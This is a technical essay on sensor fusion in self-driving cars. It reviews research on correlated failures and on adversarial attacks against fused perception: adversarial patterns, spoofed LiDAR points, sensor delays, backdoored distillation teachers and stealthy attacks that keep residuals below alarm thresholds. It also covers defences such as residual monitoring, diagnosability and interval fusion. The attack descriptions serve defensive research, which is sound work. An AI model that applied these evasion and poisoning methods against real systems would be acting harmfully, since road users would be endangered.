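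Engineers would also have to show that the correlation is low enough, which is as hard as the original problem. An estimate of a correlation from N observations has a statistical error of roughly 1/√N. For the product rule to hold approximately, ρ must be no larger than p, so the error must be below p, and N must be above 1/p². But independent channels fail together only once every 1/p² cases on average. A test long enough to establish independence is therefore about as long as a test of the whole system. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

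Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between the errors of small image classifiers. Two networks trained on the same handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71. Using a different architecture or different starting weights barely changed the correlation, but training the networks on separate sets of images lowered it to 0.58. They then trained five networks on letters, each right about 91% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least three of the five would be right in 99.4% of cases. In the experiment, at least three were right in 92% of cases, so a majority vote was only about one percentage point more accurate than a single network.

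Even among the eighth of the letters that two networks were most certain about, their errors coincided completely. Some of these errors may have come from badly written or wrongly labelled letters, which no network could have got right.

Different views helped more. When each of five networks was given views of three-dimensional digits from a different angle, the average error correlation fell to about 0.25. The networks were right 75% of the time on average, and a majority of them were right in 82% of cases, compared with the 90% expected if their errors were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues stress that errors from real cameras, LiDAR and radar may be less correlated than those from these toy views. The networks also failed far more often than a car's perception system can be allowed to, and rare errors may not be correlated to the same degree as common ones.

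Separate training data lowered the correlation but a new architecture didn't, so engineers who want independent channels also have to check where each channel's labels came from. If a LiDAR network has learned from a camera detector's labels to classify trams as buses, both channels will report a bus when a tram arrives, even though no data passes between them on the road.

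## How one compromised sensor misleads a fused system

Shared errors can be accidental, as when two channels trained on the same wrong labels both mistake a tram for a bus. An adversary tries to cause such errors deliberately, and in a fused system may need to control only one sensor. False data from that sensor can mix with features from uncompromised sensors in the fusion layers, or spread through attention to other parts of the scene. A reconstruction module can copy the false data into a neighbouring view, and a network trained on the sensor's labels can learn the error permanently.

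### What the adversary controls

*On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS*, by Panoff, Dutta and colleagues, sorts attacks by the stage at which they enter the system. An attacker can change what the sensor receives, for example by shining a laser into a LiDAR so it registers points where nothing exists. They can also exploit the way the system interprets a signal, or take over the sensor's output on its way to the computer.

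A printed pattern that makes a detector overlook a pedestrian exploits how the detector interprets the image. The camera records the pattern accurately, so a technician inspecting the camera would find no fault. The adversary still controls part of the camera's output, because some of the pixels show the pattern.

Studies also differ in how much they assume the adversary knows. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the whole network, including its weights, while in a black-box attack, the adversary can alter the input but can't inspect the network.

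### How training divides trust between sensors

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, showed with a simple linear model why a second sensor doesn't automatically protect against faults in the first. The quantity to predict is

y = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃

Only sensor 1 measures z₁, only sensor 2 measures z₂, and both measure z₃. The fused model gives a weight g₁ to sensor 1's reading of z₃ and a weight g₂ to sensor 2's. Every split with g₁ + g₂ = c₃ gives perfect predictions while both sensors work, so we can't tell from accuracy on clean data which split the model has learned.

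The split matters once a sensor is wrong. If sensor 1's readings contain independent random errors with variance σ², the expected squared error of the prediction is

σ² (c₁² + g₁²)

With c₁ = c₂ = 1, c₃ = 10 and σ² = 1, setting g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 9 gives a squared error of 2 for faults in sensor 1 and 82 for faults in sensor 2. An equal split, g₁ = g₂ = 5, gives 26 for either sensor. An adversary can do more damage than random noise by choosing errors that add up instead of partly cancelling. If both readings of one sensor are off by 1 in the same direction, the squared error under the equal split is 36.

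Kim and Ghosh tested AVOD, a camera-LiDAR detector, on KITTI, an older driving dataset. They added strong random noise to one sensor at a time and reported the worse of the two results. For easily visible cars, average precision fell from 76.4% to 47.4%. They then trained the detector with noise on one sensor at a time, updating the model each time on whichever case was worse. This raised the noisy score to 71.7% and left the clean score almost unchanged. Training with noise on both sensors at once raised the noisy score only to 61.5%.

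On moderately difficult cars, the same training raised the noisy score from 41.8% to 62.1% but lowered the clean score from 72.7% to 67.1%. The training also requires an extra pass through the network for each sensor that might fail. A different fusion layer, which learns which camera and LiDAR features to mix instead of averaging them in fixed pairs, raised the noisy score on easy cars to 62.0% without special training.

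### Objects that both sensors overlook

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used misshapen objects, such as a traffic cone that looks slightly worn, to change both the camera image and the LiDAR points. They assumed a white-box adversary who could also record the target road in advance. Their attack challenged the long-held view among engineers that fusion is a general defence because an adversary can't deceive every sensor at once.

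An attack using objects designed to deceive the fusion algorithms of Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems, succeeded in more than 91% of cases. The tests used three types of object in 100 KITTI scenes each. Objects designed against one fusion algorithm also deceived others about 75% of the time. A real LiDAR on a car failed to detect a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

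Here both networks fail on a shape that both sensors have measured, so neither sensor misleads the other. But according to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Hallyburton and colleagues showed in 2022 that false LiDAR points alone could deceive all eight detection algorithms they tested, including some that also used cameras. The attacker had no access to the networks.

### Altered images with intact LiDAR

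Attacking the camera is a harder test, because camera-LiDAR detectors usually depend more on the LiDAR. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) attacked six such detectors by altering only the camera images. The attacker had white-box access and recordings of the target scene or vehicle.

In one experiment they digitally inserted a printed pattern into images of the road in front of a stationary car, and measured how well the detectors found everything nearby. In another they put a pattern on the back of one vehicle and measured the confidence with which the detectors found that vehicle. The table gives the results without and with the pattern:

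| Detector | mAP, pattern on the road | Confidence, pattern on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

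BEVFusion-MIT, whose processing is described in the first section, and BEVFusion-PKU are different systems that share a name. The mAP scores come from a single scene, so they aren't comparable with results on the full nuScenes dataset.

The pattern on the vehicle worked against every detector, even though it covered only about a ninth of the vehicle's rear and the LiDAR points still showed a complete vehicle. The fusion models lost 79% of their confidence on average, compared with 90% for the camera-only model, so the LiDAR provided only a little protection. Detection of other objects hardly changed.

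The pattern on the road affected only the two BEVFusion systems, where it hid pedestrians and vehicles that it didn't touch. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the image encoder. Both systems use a Swin Transformer, whose attention layers combine information from distant parts of the image, while most of the others use a ResNet, which works mainly with small neighbourhoods. When they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, its sensitive areas were more concentrated on the objects. They therefore recommend a ResNet as a defence. It can limit how far false evidence spreads, but the detectors with a ResNet were still vulnerable to a pattern on the object.

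The effect also depended on distance. A larger pattern on the road reduced BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% to 71% when it lay 7 to 9 m away, but by less than 1% at 10 m. In a physical test, the researchers photographed three people and a printed pattern on a closed road, then used the photographs to replace the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames. Average confidence for the three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217, below the detection threshold of 0.3. No one drove a car with this system towards the pattern, so the test doesn't show how a complete vehicle would behave.

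### Why false evidence can be worse than none

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how an altered image can overrule an intact LiDAR. Suppose a detector adds a score from each sensor, subtracts 1 and converts the total *s* to a confidence with

1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

In this example, a fused detector adds its sensors' scores to a bias of −1 and converts the total to a confidence with a sigmoid. For a real pedestrian, the LiDAR and camera each contribute 2, so the total is 3 and the confidence is 95%. If the camera fails and contributes 0, the total is 1 and the confidence is still 73%. If an adversary pushes the camera's score to −4, the total is −3 and the confidence falls to 5%, even though the LiDAR's score is unchanged.

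Decision fusion limits what an adversary can do with one compromised sensor, but the limit depends on the rule for combining the sensors' detections. If the system accepts any object that either sensor reports, an adversary who controls the camera can add a false pedestrian but can't remove one that the LiDAR has found. If both sensors must report an object, the adversary can remove a real pedestrian but can't add a false one. Apollo and Autoware use decision fusion, and Cao and colleagues defeated it by deceiving both sensors at once.

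### Tests from 2025 and 2026

There is still little research on this problem. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and classed only six as attacks on the fusion stage. Sixteen of the studies proposed defences involving several sensors, often without testing whether fusion would stop the attack they studied.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five algorithms that combine cameras and radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. The black-box attacks altered either the images or the radar points in the nuScenes dataset, never both. The camera attacks were seven kinds of blur and a distortion like that of an extra lens in front of the camera. Even moderate camera attacks severely degraded performance on both tasks, although the radar data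 remained intact. The three radar attacks had smaller effects, especially on object detection.

The researchers attribute the difference to the networks' dependence on dense image features and to the filters that many systems apply to sparse radar points. This resembles the uneven split in Kim and Ghosh's model. A network that gives radar little weight is hard to mislead through the radar, but for the same reason the radar can't correct a false image. The comparison between the two sensors is only approximate, since the strength of a blur and a change to radar points can't be measured on a common scale. The camera attacks also weren't tailored to each network, so the results may understate what a better-informed adversary could do.

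In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated false and missing LiDAR points in recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset. They assumed a black-box adversary near the road with a laser. They counted an attack meant to inject a false vehicle as successful if the detector drew a box that overlapped that vehicle with an IoU of at least 0.7. An attack meant to remove a real vehicle succeeded if no box overlapped the vehicle that much.

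The nine detectors in the test ranged from a 2021 design to one published in 2026. Those that scored better on ordinary data tended to resist removal better but were more easily deceived by injected vehicles. The two robustness rankings were strongly and inversely related (R² = 0.87). Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to injected vehicles to the common training practice of pasting recorded objects into other scenes. A network trained this way probably learns to accept a vehicle even if it doesn't fit its surroundings. Only one of the nine detectors, LoGoNet, also used cameras, so the test gives little evidence on how much cameras help against false LiDAR points.

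An adversary may be able to mislead a fused system by delaying one sensor's data, without falsifying any measurement. *Safety in Embodied AI* reports that in DejaVu, a 2025 study of fusion detectors on nuScenes, delaying the LiDAR by one frame reduced mAP by 88.5%, and delaying the camera by three frames reduced an object-tracking score by 73%. The LiDAR result is more serious if a frame means one LiDAR sweep, because consecutive sweeps are only a twentieth of a second apart. The labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, long enough for a car travelling at 10 m/s to move 5 m.

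Using earlier frames protects a detector against some attacks but not others. Older studies reviewed in *SABER* (2025) found that camera detectors were generally more robust to patterns added to flat images when they used several frames and a bird's-eye view. *SABER* itself attacks with an object that stays in one place in the scene, appears in the correct perspective in every view and frame, and disrupts the detection of other vehicles. *AdvMTO* (2026) extends such attacks to detectors that combine cameras and LiDAR. It also includes the object in past frames, so a detector that compares the current frame with past ones finds the same false evidence in both.

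The newer tests therefore give no reason to think that current fusion designs have solved the problem. The clearest new evidence is about cameras and radar. The strongest result for altered images with intact LiDAR still comes from Cheng and colleagues, who tested detectors published by 2023.

### Reconstruction and routing

Filling in a failed sensor's data from a compromised sensor can give an adversary influence over both. Suppose an adversary makes camera A always report the wrong colour of a traffic signal, while cameras B and C are honest and each right 90% of the time. If B's and C's errors are independent, a majority vote is right whenever both are right, which is 81% of the time. If C can no longer detect colour and the system fills in its reading from A, the vote is always wrong.

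M-BEV could spread false evidence in a similar way, because it rebuilds a missing view partly from the edges of its neighbours. If the rear camera has failed and an adversary controls a neighbouring one, false content in the overlap can also affect the rebuilt rear view. This can happen only while a view is missing. The published tests of M-BEV, M²-Occ and SafeMap described earlier withheld cameras but included no hostile ones, so they don't show how large this effect would be.

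Zhuo and colleagues included adversarial attacks in their tests of RESBev and report that it made several bird's-eye-view networks more robust to them. This is plausible because RESBev takes little from the present images, but its reliance on earlier frames would be a weakness if the adversary had already altered those. The result also concerns prediction over time, so it doesn't show whether copying from a neighbouring camera is safe.

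Routing could reduce or increase exposure to a compromised sensor. In SARFusion, a false image can't directly change a box from the LiDAR branch, but an adversary may be able to influence which branch the router selects. MoME's router evidently performed poorly on very dark images, and an adversary's image may be even harder to recognise as compromised, since most of it looks normal. Measuring the effect would require attacks that target the router as well as the detector, but the tests of MoME and SARFusion discussed earlier used only accidental damage.

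### Finding the odd one out

If one sensor is false and the others are honest, their features should contradict each other. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) describes a network trained to find the contradiction. It receives the features of all *k* sensors and produces *k* + 1 probabilities, one for each sensor being the false one and one for all being clean. During training, the engineers know which sensor they have altered, and the penalty is

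L = −log p_true

where p_true is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. To keep the penalty low, the network has to learn what the sensors' features normally have in common. The fusion model can then use this comparison to rely less on the false sensor.

This defence assumes that at most one sensor is producing false data. Cao and colleagues' objects alter the camera image and the LiDAR points consistently, so there may be no contradiction to find. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) also coordinates false camera and LiDAR data so that they agree. Even when only one sensor's data is false, the comparison only covers facts that at least two sensors measure. LiDAR data can contradict camera data about whether there is a lorry ahead, but not about the colour of a signal.

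When only two sensors disagree, the contradiction alone doesn't show which one is wrong. The network has to use other signs, such as features that look unusual for one of the sensors, and these may not appear in a new kind of attack. Three sensors help only if their outputs are independent. In the traffic signal example, A's colour is false and C's is a copy of A's, so B disagrees with both even though it is the only camera that measured the colour correctly. Engineers should therefore leave filled-in features out of the comparison.

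### A poisoned teacher

A compromised sensor can also do damage during training, even if the system receives no false data at run time. But a LiDAR model trained to match a camera model's outputs learns only the camera model's errors that are predictable from the LiDAR data, which limits the errors an adversary can introduce this way.

Suppose an adversary has planted a rule that makes the teacher overlook any lorry with a certain sticker, and one lorry in 100 has the sticker. The LiDAR doesn't detect the sticker. If the stickers are on lorries of every shape, the student gets the correct label for 99% of lorries and its behaviour will hardly change. But if every tanker has a sticker and no other lorry does, the student learns to overlook tankers, and will still overlook them after the stickers are gone.

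A hidden rule of this kind, which acts only when a particular trigger appears, is called a backdoor. The available studies of backdoors in distillation concern image networks that teach other image networks:

- In *BackWeak* (2025), the adversary publishes a teacher that works normally on ordinary images. The adversary doesn't know how the victim will train the student or on what data, but wants the backdoor to pass to the student anyway.
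- In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the teacher is clean and the adversary controls part of the images used for distillation. The student still acquired a backdoor when only 10% of those images were poisoned, and performed competitively on clean ones.

Checking the teacher is therefore not enough, because the recordings also need a trustworthy origin.

A backdoor can also pass from teacher to student through feature imitation. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) describes an earlier attack in which a trigger fixes some of the teacher's internal values, and the student learns to reproduce them. The paper proposes a distillation method meant to resist backdoored teachers. It is unclear whether these attacks and defences work between a camera and a LiDAR, because the student's sensor may not register the trigger.

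### Vehicles that share perception

Cars can also exchange what they perceive, so one car can learn of a pedestrian hidden from its own sensors. Each sending car acts as an additional sensor that the receiving car can't inspect. A compromised sending car can report an object that doesn't exist or omit a real one.

The format of the messages determines whether a false one can also erase objects that the receiving car has detected itself. If partners send finished bounding boxes and the car keeps all its own detections, a false message can only add objects. If they send features that the car's network combines with its own, false features can lower the score of a real pedestrian, as the altered images did in the earlier calculation. False messages can also erase a real object if a rule lets partners vote to remove it.

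*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence called ROBOSAC. The car first detects objects with its own sensors. It then picks a random group of partners, detects objects again with their help and compares the two results. If they differ too much, it rejects the group and tries another until it reaches a consensus. The method doesn't require advance knowledge of the type of attack.

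Larger groups usually improve perception, but are more likely to include an attacker. If *m* of *n* partners are compromised, the chance that a random group of *s* partners is clean is

C(*n* − *m*, *s*) / C(*n*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With five partners, this gives:

| Partners in the group | Clean group, one attacker | Clean group, two attackers |
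|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% |

With two attackers, a car using three partners needs ten attempts on average to draw a group with no attackers. If each attempt took a tenth of a second, ten attempts would take one second, during which a car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 10 m. Using only one partner would reduce the average to fewer than two attempts, but the car would lose most of the benefit of sharing.

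The comparison also assumes that the car's own perception is sound. If an adversary controls the car's front camera, honest partners will contradict the car's result, and the car may reject those partners.

False reports are hardest to detect when they describe something the receiving car can't see, which is also the situation that shared perception is meant for. An honest partner's report of a pedestrian behind a parked lorry differs from what the receiving car detects alone, just as a fabricated report would. A threshold on that difference will therefore reject both reports if it is strict and accept both if it is loose. Li and colleagues' consensus test works best when a false message changes many objects that the car can check for itself. If the message adds a single pedestrian that only one partner could see, the car has no second measurement to check it against.

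## Deciding which sensor to believe

When two sensors measure the same thing, the system can use each to test the other. A network that fills in a failed camera's output can also help with this. Suppose it has learned to predict camera C's output from cameras A and B. While C still works, the system can compare the prediction ŷ with C's actual reading y. The difference is the residual:

r = y − ŷ

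If the network predicts a brightness of 180 for a lamp and sensor C records 176, the residual is −4, which may be ordinary noise. If C records 60, the residual is −120, and either C or the prediction is probably wrong.

Now suppose C fails and the system puts the prediction in place of C's reading. The comparison becomes

r = ŷ − ŷ = 0

The residual is zero in every frame, even if A is faulty and the prediction is badly wrong, so a monitor that receives only the repaired data will never detect a fault in C. Repairing C's data this way conflicts with checking it, as happened when predicted colour replaced the colour camera's image.

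### The steps of a residual test

A complete test has four steps:

1. Predict each sensor's reading from the other sensors, or from its own past.
2. Compare the prediction with the raw reading.
3. Raise an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold.
4. Use the pattern of alarms to name the faulty sensor.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of small faults. If ordinary residuals follow a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations gives a false alarm in 0.27% of tests, or one every 37 seconds at ten independent tests a second. A threshold of five standard deviations would reduce this to one every two days. However, a fault that shifts the readings by two standard deviations would take more than a minute on average to trigger an alarm at the higher threshold, compared with about 0.6 seconds at the lower one. Some monitors therefore add up residuals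 over time to catch small, persistent errors, as Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues (2020) note in *The More the Merrier*.

*Tamper-Proofing Imagery from Distributed Sensors Using Learned Blockchain Consensus* (Wissner-Gross, Willard and Weston) applies all four steps to cameras with different views of the same place. The system reduced each image to the sum of its pixel values. For each pair of cameras, it learned the average difference between these sums and how much that difference varied. It counted an anomaly when a new difference was more than three standard deviations from the average. With four cameras, each belongs to three pairs, and the system named any camera whose three pairs were all anomalous in two successive rounds, for a total of six anomalies.

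The simulation had four cameras on a tower above a road junction, with a new image about every five seconds. In one scenario, all the cameras worked. In the other three, one camera falsely showed an empty road, a vehicle that wasn't there, or only part of a real vehicle. After a short learning period, the system correctly identified that camera in all three scenarios and never flagged a camera in the normal one.

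This was an easy test, with one vehicle and one false camera at a time. A sum of pixel values doesn't record where things are, so an adversary could move a pedestrian across the image without changing the sum. The system also updated its averages with every new image, so it might have come to treat a slow enough change as normal.

### Two sensors can reveal a fault but not its place

A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so engineers distinguish fault detection, or establishing that something is wrong, from fault identification, or finding what is wrong.

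Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, took a theory of identification from research on computers with several processors. In this theory, units test each other. A working unit's verdict is always correct, while a faulty unit's verdict can be anything. A system of *n* units is *t*-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty unit, provided that no more than *t* are faulty. This requires three conditions:

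- There are at least 2*t* + 1 units.
- At least *t* other units test each unit.
- For every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* units tests more than *p* units outside the group.

The first condition is necessary because, with only 2*t* units, *t* faulty ones could agree on a false answer while the other *t* agreed on the true one, and the results wouldn't show which group was right. Identifying even one faulty sensor therefore requires at least three sensors.

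The other conditions concern who tests whom. Suppose five units stand in a ring and each tests only the next. Unit 5 reports that unit 1 is faulty, and all the other tests pass. If there is at most one fault, unit 1 must be the faulty unit. If there may be two, unit 2 could also be faulty, because only unit 1 tests it and a faulty unit's results are unreliable. Five units would be enough to identify two faults if each also tested the unit after next, so adding tests can sometimes make extra units unnecessary.

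The cameras on the nuScenes car also form a ring, since each overlaps only with its two neighbours. If one camera's entire image is blurred, it will conflict with both neighbours' images, and the system can identify the faulty camera as long as there is only one. But a false pedestrian in a single overlap causes only one conflict, between two cameras. To determine which is wrong, the system needs the LiDAR or another sensor that covers the same spot.

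### Eighteen tests on Apollo

Real tests give false alarms and miss faults. Two classifiers trained on similar data may also make the same mistake, in which case comparing their outputs will not reveal it (see the discussion of correlated failure). In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) therefore added probabilities to the theory and tried it on Baidu's Apollo in a driving simulator.

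One study compared four lists of objects, one each from the camera, LiDAR, radar and fusion step. For each of the six pairs of lists, three tests checked whether the lists had the same number of objects, whether matching objects were less than 2.5 m apart, and whether those objects had the same category. The 18 tests ran every 0.3 seconds in scenes such as a lorry lying on its side or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle.

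The best of their methods overall, a factor graph, learned how often each fault occurs and how reliably each test responds to it, then computed the most probable set of faults. A much simpler method used a fixed ranking. When two outputs disagreed, it blamed the one lower in the order radar, fusion, LiDAR, camera. A third method blamed both. The table shows how accurately each method labelled the outputs, and the modules that produced them, as faulty or sound:

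| Method | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Fixed ranking | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Blame both | 89.1% | 72.1% |

The fixed ranking of sensors did nearly as well as the factor graph on output faults and better on module faults. It suits accidental faults, which are more common in some sensors than in others. It works poorly against an adversary, because an attacker who controls the radar, the top-ranked sensor, can override all the others.

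These accuracies also count all the cases in which a method correctly found no fault. When the factor graph reported a fault, it was right 85% of the time, but it caught only 67% of the faults. Three of the six pairs include the fused list, which Apollo computes from the other three lists, so these comparisons are less independent than they look.

### Intervals that should overlap

When several sensors measure the same quantity, such as distance or speed, a method published by the computer scientist Keith Marzullo in 1990 can guarantee a range for the true value without using probabilities. *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues) explains and builds on it. Each sensor gives an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most *f* of *n* sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least *n* − *f* of these intervals.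 The fusion interval is the smallest interval containing every point that lies in at least *n* − *f* of them, so it must contain the true value.

Suppose five sensors measure the distance to a lorry:

| Sensor | Interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 to 21.0 m |
| 2 | 19.5 to 21.5 m |
| 3 | 20.0 to 22.0 m |
| 4 | 18.5 to 20.5 m |
| 5 | 26.0 to 28.0 m |

If at most one sensor is faulty, the true distance lies in at least four of the five intervals, so it is between 20.0 and 20.5 m. Sensor 5's interval doesn't touch this range, so sensor 5 must be faulty. If two sensors may be faulty, the true distance is only guaranteed to lie in three of the intervals, and the range widens to between 19.5 and 21.0 m.

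The result is useful only if fewer than half of the sensors are faulty, because otherwise the fusion interval can become arbitrarily wide. The guarantee also fails if engineers set *f* too low or make the intervals too narrow.

A careful adversary can make the fused estimate less precise without being detected. If sensor 5 instead reports 20.5 to 22.5 m, the fusion interval with *f* = 1 runs from 20.0 to 21.0 m. This interval still contains the true distance but is twice as wide as before. Because it overlaps sensor 5's interval, the method does not flag the sensor as faulty.

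### Removing any 2s sensors

Sensors that measure different quantities can also check each other over time. Successive positions from a satellite receiver determine a car's speed, so they can reveal a false speedometer reading. The theory of secure state estimation covers such cases. In this theory, the state is the set of quantities the system needs to know, such as position and speed, and *s* is the largest number of sensors that an adversary might control.

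According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), when up to *s* sensors are attacked, the state can be recovered exactly if and only if the remaining sensors still determine it after any 2*s* sensors are removed. This applies to linear systems with known equations and no noise.

To tolerate *s* false sensors, a system must be able to determine the state after losing any 2*s* sensors. Suppose it can't, so that for some set of 2*s* sensors, the readings from the rest fit two different states, P and Q. If P is the true state, an adversary who controls half of the removed sensors can make them report what they would under Q. If Q is the true state, an adversary who controls the other half can make those report what they would under P. All the readings are the same in both cases, so no program can tell P from Q.

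The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two states each fit the readings with at most *s* false sensors. Then at most 2*s* sensors are false under at least one of the two states, and the rest fit both. If those remaining sensors determine the state, the two states must be the same.

*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) points out that recovery is impossible once an adversary controls half or more of the sensors. The limit is often much lower. For example, a car with two colour cameras, a LiDAR and two radars has five sensors, but only the cameras can determine the colour of a traffic signal. The car therefore can't reliably recover the colour if even one camera is compromised, though it might still recover the distance to a lorry with one or two compromised sensors. Engineers have to check the limit separately for each fact the car relies on.

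### Attacks among passing faults

Sensors can fail briefly without being attacked, as when a satellite receiver loses its signal in a tunnel or a wheel slips on snow. Interval fusion treats these brief faults the same way as attacks. Park and colleagues instead allow each sensor a certain number of faulty readings within a time window.

One method compares sensors in pairs. If the intervals around two readings don't overlap, at least one of the readings is faulty. If this happens more often within a window than the two sensors' combined fault allowances permit, at least one of the sensors has a lasting fault or is under attack. When at most *a* sensors can be under attack, the method flags any sensor that has such a conflict with more than *a* others, because if that sensor were sound, more than *a* others would have to be under attack.

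This rule can work even when most sensors are compromised, because it flags a sensor only when the evidence is conclusive. Unlike *t*-diagnosability, it does not guarantee finding every attacker.

Park and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that measured its speed with a sensor on each side's wheels and a satellite receiver. They added false data to one sensor at a time in recordings of 17 drives. One attack added a constant 0.8 m/s and another a random amount up to 0.8 m/s. In the third, the adversary knew the other sensors' readings and chose false ones that made the fusion interval as wide as possible. The table gives the share of tests that raised an alarm:

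| Method | No attack | Constant error | Random error | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval fusion | 0.06% | 62.7% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Pairs, 1 s window | 0.64% | 99.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Pairs, 5 s window | 0% | 100% | 93.3% | 0% |
| Pairs, 20 s window | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Allowing for some faulty readings helped because the intervals could then be narrower. For interval fusion, the satellite receiver needed a margin of 0.48 m/s to cover its worst readings, but 0.19 m/s was enough when nine readings in 50 were allowed to be faulty. The researchers found that longer windows improved detection and delayed it only slightly.

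None of the methods helped against the tailored attack. An adversary who keeps the number of falsified readings within the allowance would also escape detection, and Park and colleagues left that case for later work.

### Sensors held in reserve

An adversary can tailor an attack only to sensors they know about. Giraldo and colleagues therefore added sensors that a chemical plant doesn't need for normal operation. These can stay silent until the monitor queries them, so an intruder watching the plant's network won't see them.

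The researchers used a simulated plant connected to real industrial control equipment. The reactor's normal pressure was 2,800 kPa, and the plant shut down at 3,000 kPa. Their adversary knew the prediction ŷ and the alarm threshold τ, and sent false pressure readings that kept the residual exactly at τ, never above it, so no alarm sounded. The controller acted on the false readings, and the real pressure rose until the plant shut down.

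Pressure in the product separator, another vessel, normally rises and falls with pressure in the reactor (their correlation was 0.96). A monitor that also used this reading detected the attack quickly. When the adversary controlled both sensors and stayed below the threshold, the pressure moved only slightly from normal. Adding an unrelated sensor didn't prevent the shutdown, so a reserve sensor has to measure something that the attack affects.

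After detecting an attack, the system replaced the false reactor pressure with an estimate from a third vessel, the stripper, and the plant kept running close to normal. But using the stripper's sensor for the repair means it can no longer check the reactor pressure, because the estimate is derived from it. The separator's sensor can still check the estimate, as long as the system doesn't also use it for the repair.

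### Five cameras, three measurements

A vote among cameras has the same problem. Suppose five cameras, A to E, vote on whether a traffic signal is red or green. C and D fail, and the system fills in both of their labels from A. If an adversary then takes control of A and makes it always report the wrong colour, the adversary controls three of the five votes, enough to outvote B and E.

The table shows how often the majority is right:

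| Votes counted | All working cameras honest | A compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Five measured labels | 99.1% | 94.8% |
| Three measured labels and two copies of A | 90.0% | 0% |
| Three measured labels only | 97.2% | 81.0% |

Leaving out the copies gives better results in both columns and a correct count of how many faults the system can tolerate. Five units could meet the first condition for identifying two faults, but after C and D fail, only three labels are measured, which is enough to identify only one.

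Copies also disrupt the rule for identifying a compromised sensor. Suppose at most one camera is compromised, and B and E currently have the right colour. A, C and D each contradict two cameras, while B and E each contradict three. Park and colleagues' rule would flag all five, since each contradicts more than one other. A program that first removed the camera with the most contradictions would remove a correct one. Without the copies, A contradicts two cameras and B and E contradict one each, so the rule correctly identifies A.

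Even a fair count of agreeing measurements is reliable only if some measurements remain accurate. If something alters all of them consistently, they will agree but be wrong. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents text-based test cases where this happens.

### Tesla, Waymo and "sensor contention"

Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether a car should have sensors that can contradict its cameras. In August 2025, Elon Musk wrote that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention". If they disagree with the cameras, he asked, "which one wins?" He said this was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, and gave it as a reason for turning off the radars in Teslas. Electrek (2025), which quotes the statement, adds that Tesla's engineers had reportedly tried to persuade him to keep radar.

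Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* reports that Tesla's planned Cybercab has eight cameras and no LiDAR or radar. Waymo's fifth-generation system has 29 cameras, five LiDARs and six radars, according to Newscontroller's *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025).

Musk's example about highways was soon out of date. Newscontroller reports that Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to selected users in November 2025. But Musk's general question still needs an answer.

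A calculation with invented numbers shows when he would be right. Suppose a car makes 100,000 decisions about whether the road ahead is clear, and there is an obstacle in 100 of them. The camera misses one obstacle and raises no false alarms. The radar detects 99% of obstacles, but also reports one in 1% of the cases where the road is clear. It will report an obstacle that the camera doesn't about 1,000 times, and will be right about once. Always following the radar would make the car brake needlessly about 1,000 times to avoid one collision, while always following the camera would make the radar useless. But if the radar raised a false alarm in only 0.01% of clear cases, it would contradict the camera about eleven times and be right in one of them, so slowing down each time would be reasonable.

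The harm from an extra sensor depends on how often it is wrong and on what the car does when the sensors disagree. The car can brake gently and wait for another frame, or check a third sensor, before deciding which sensor to believe.

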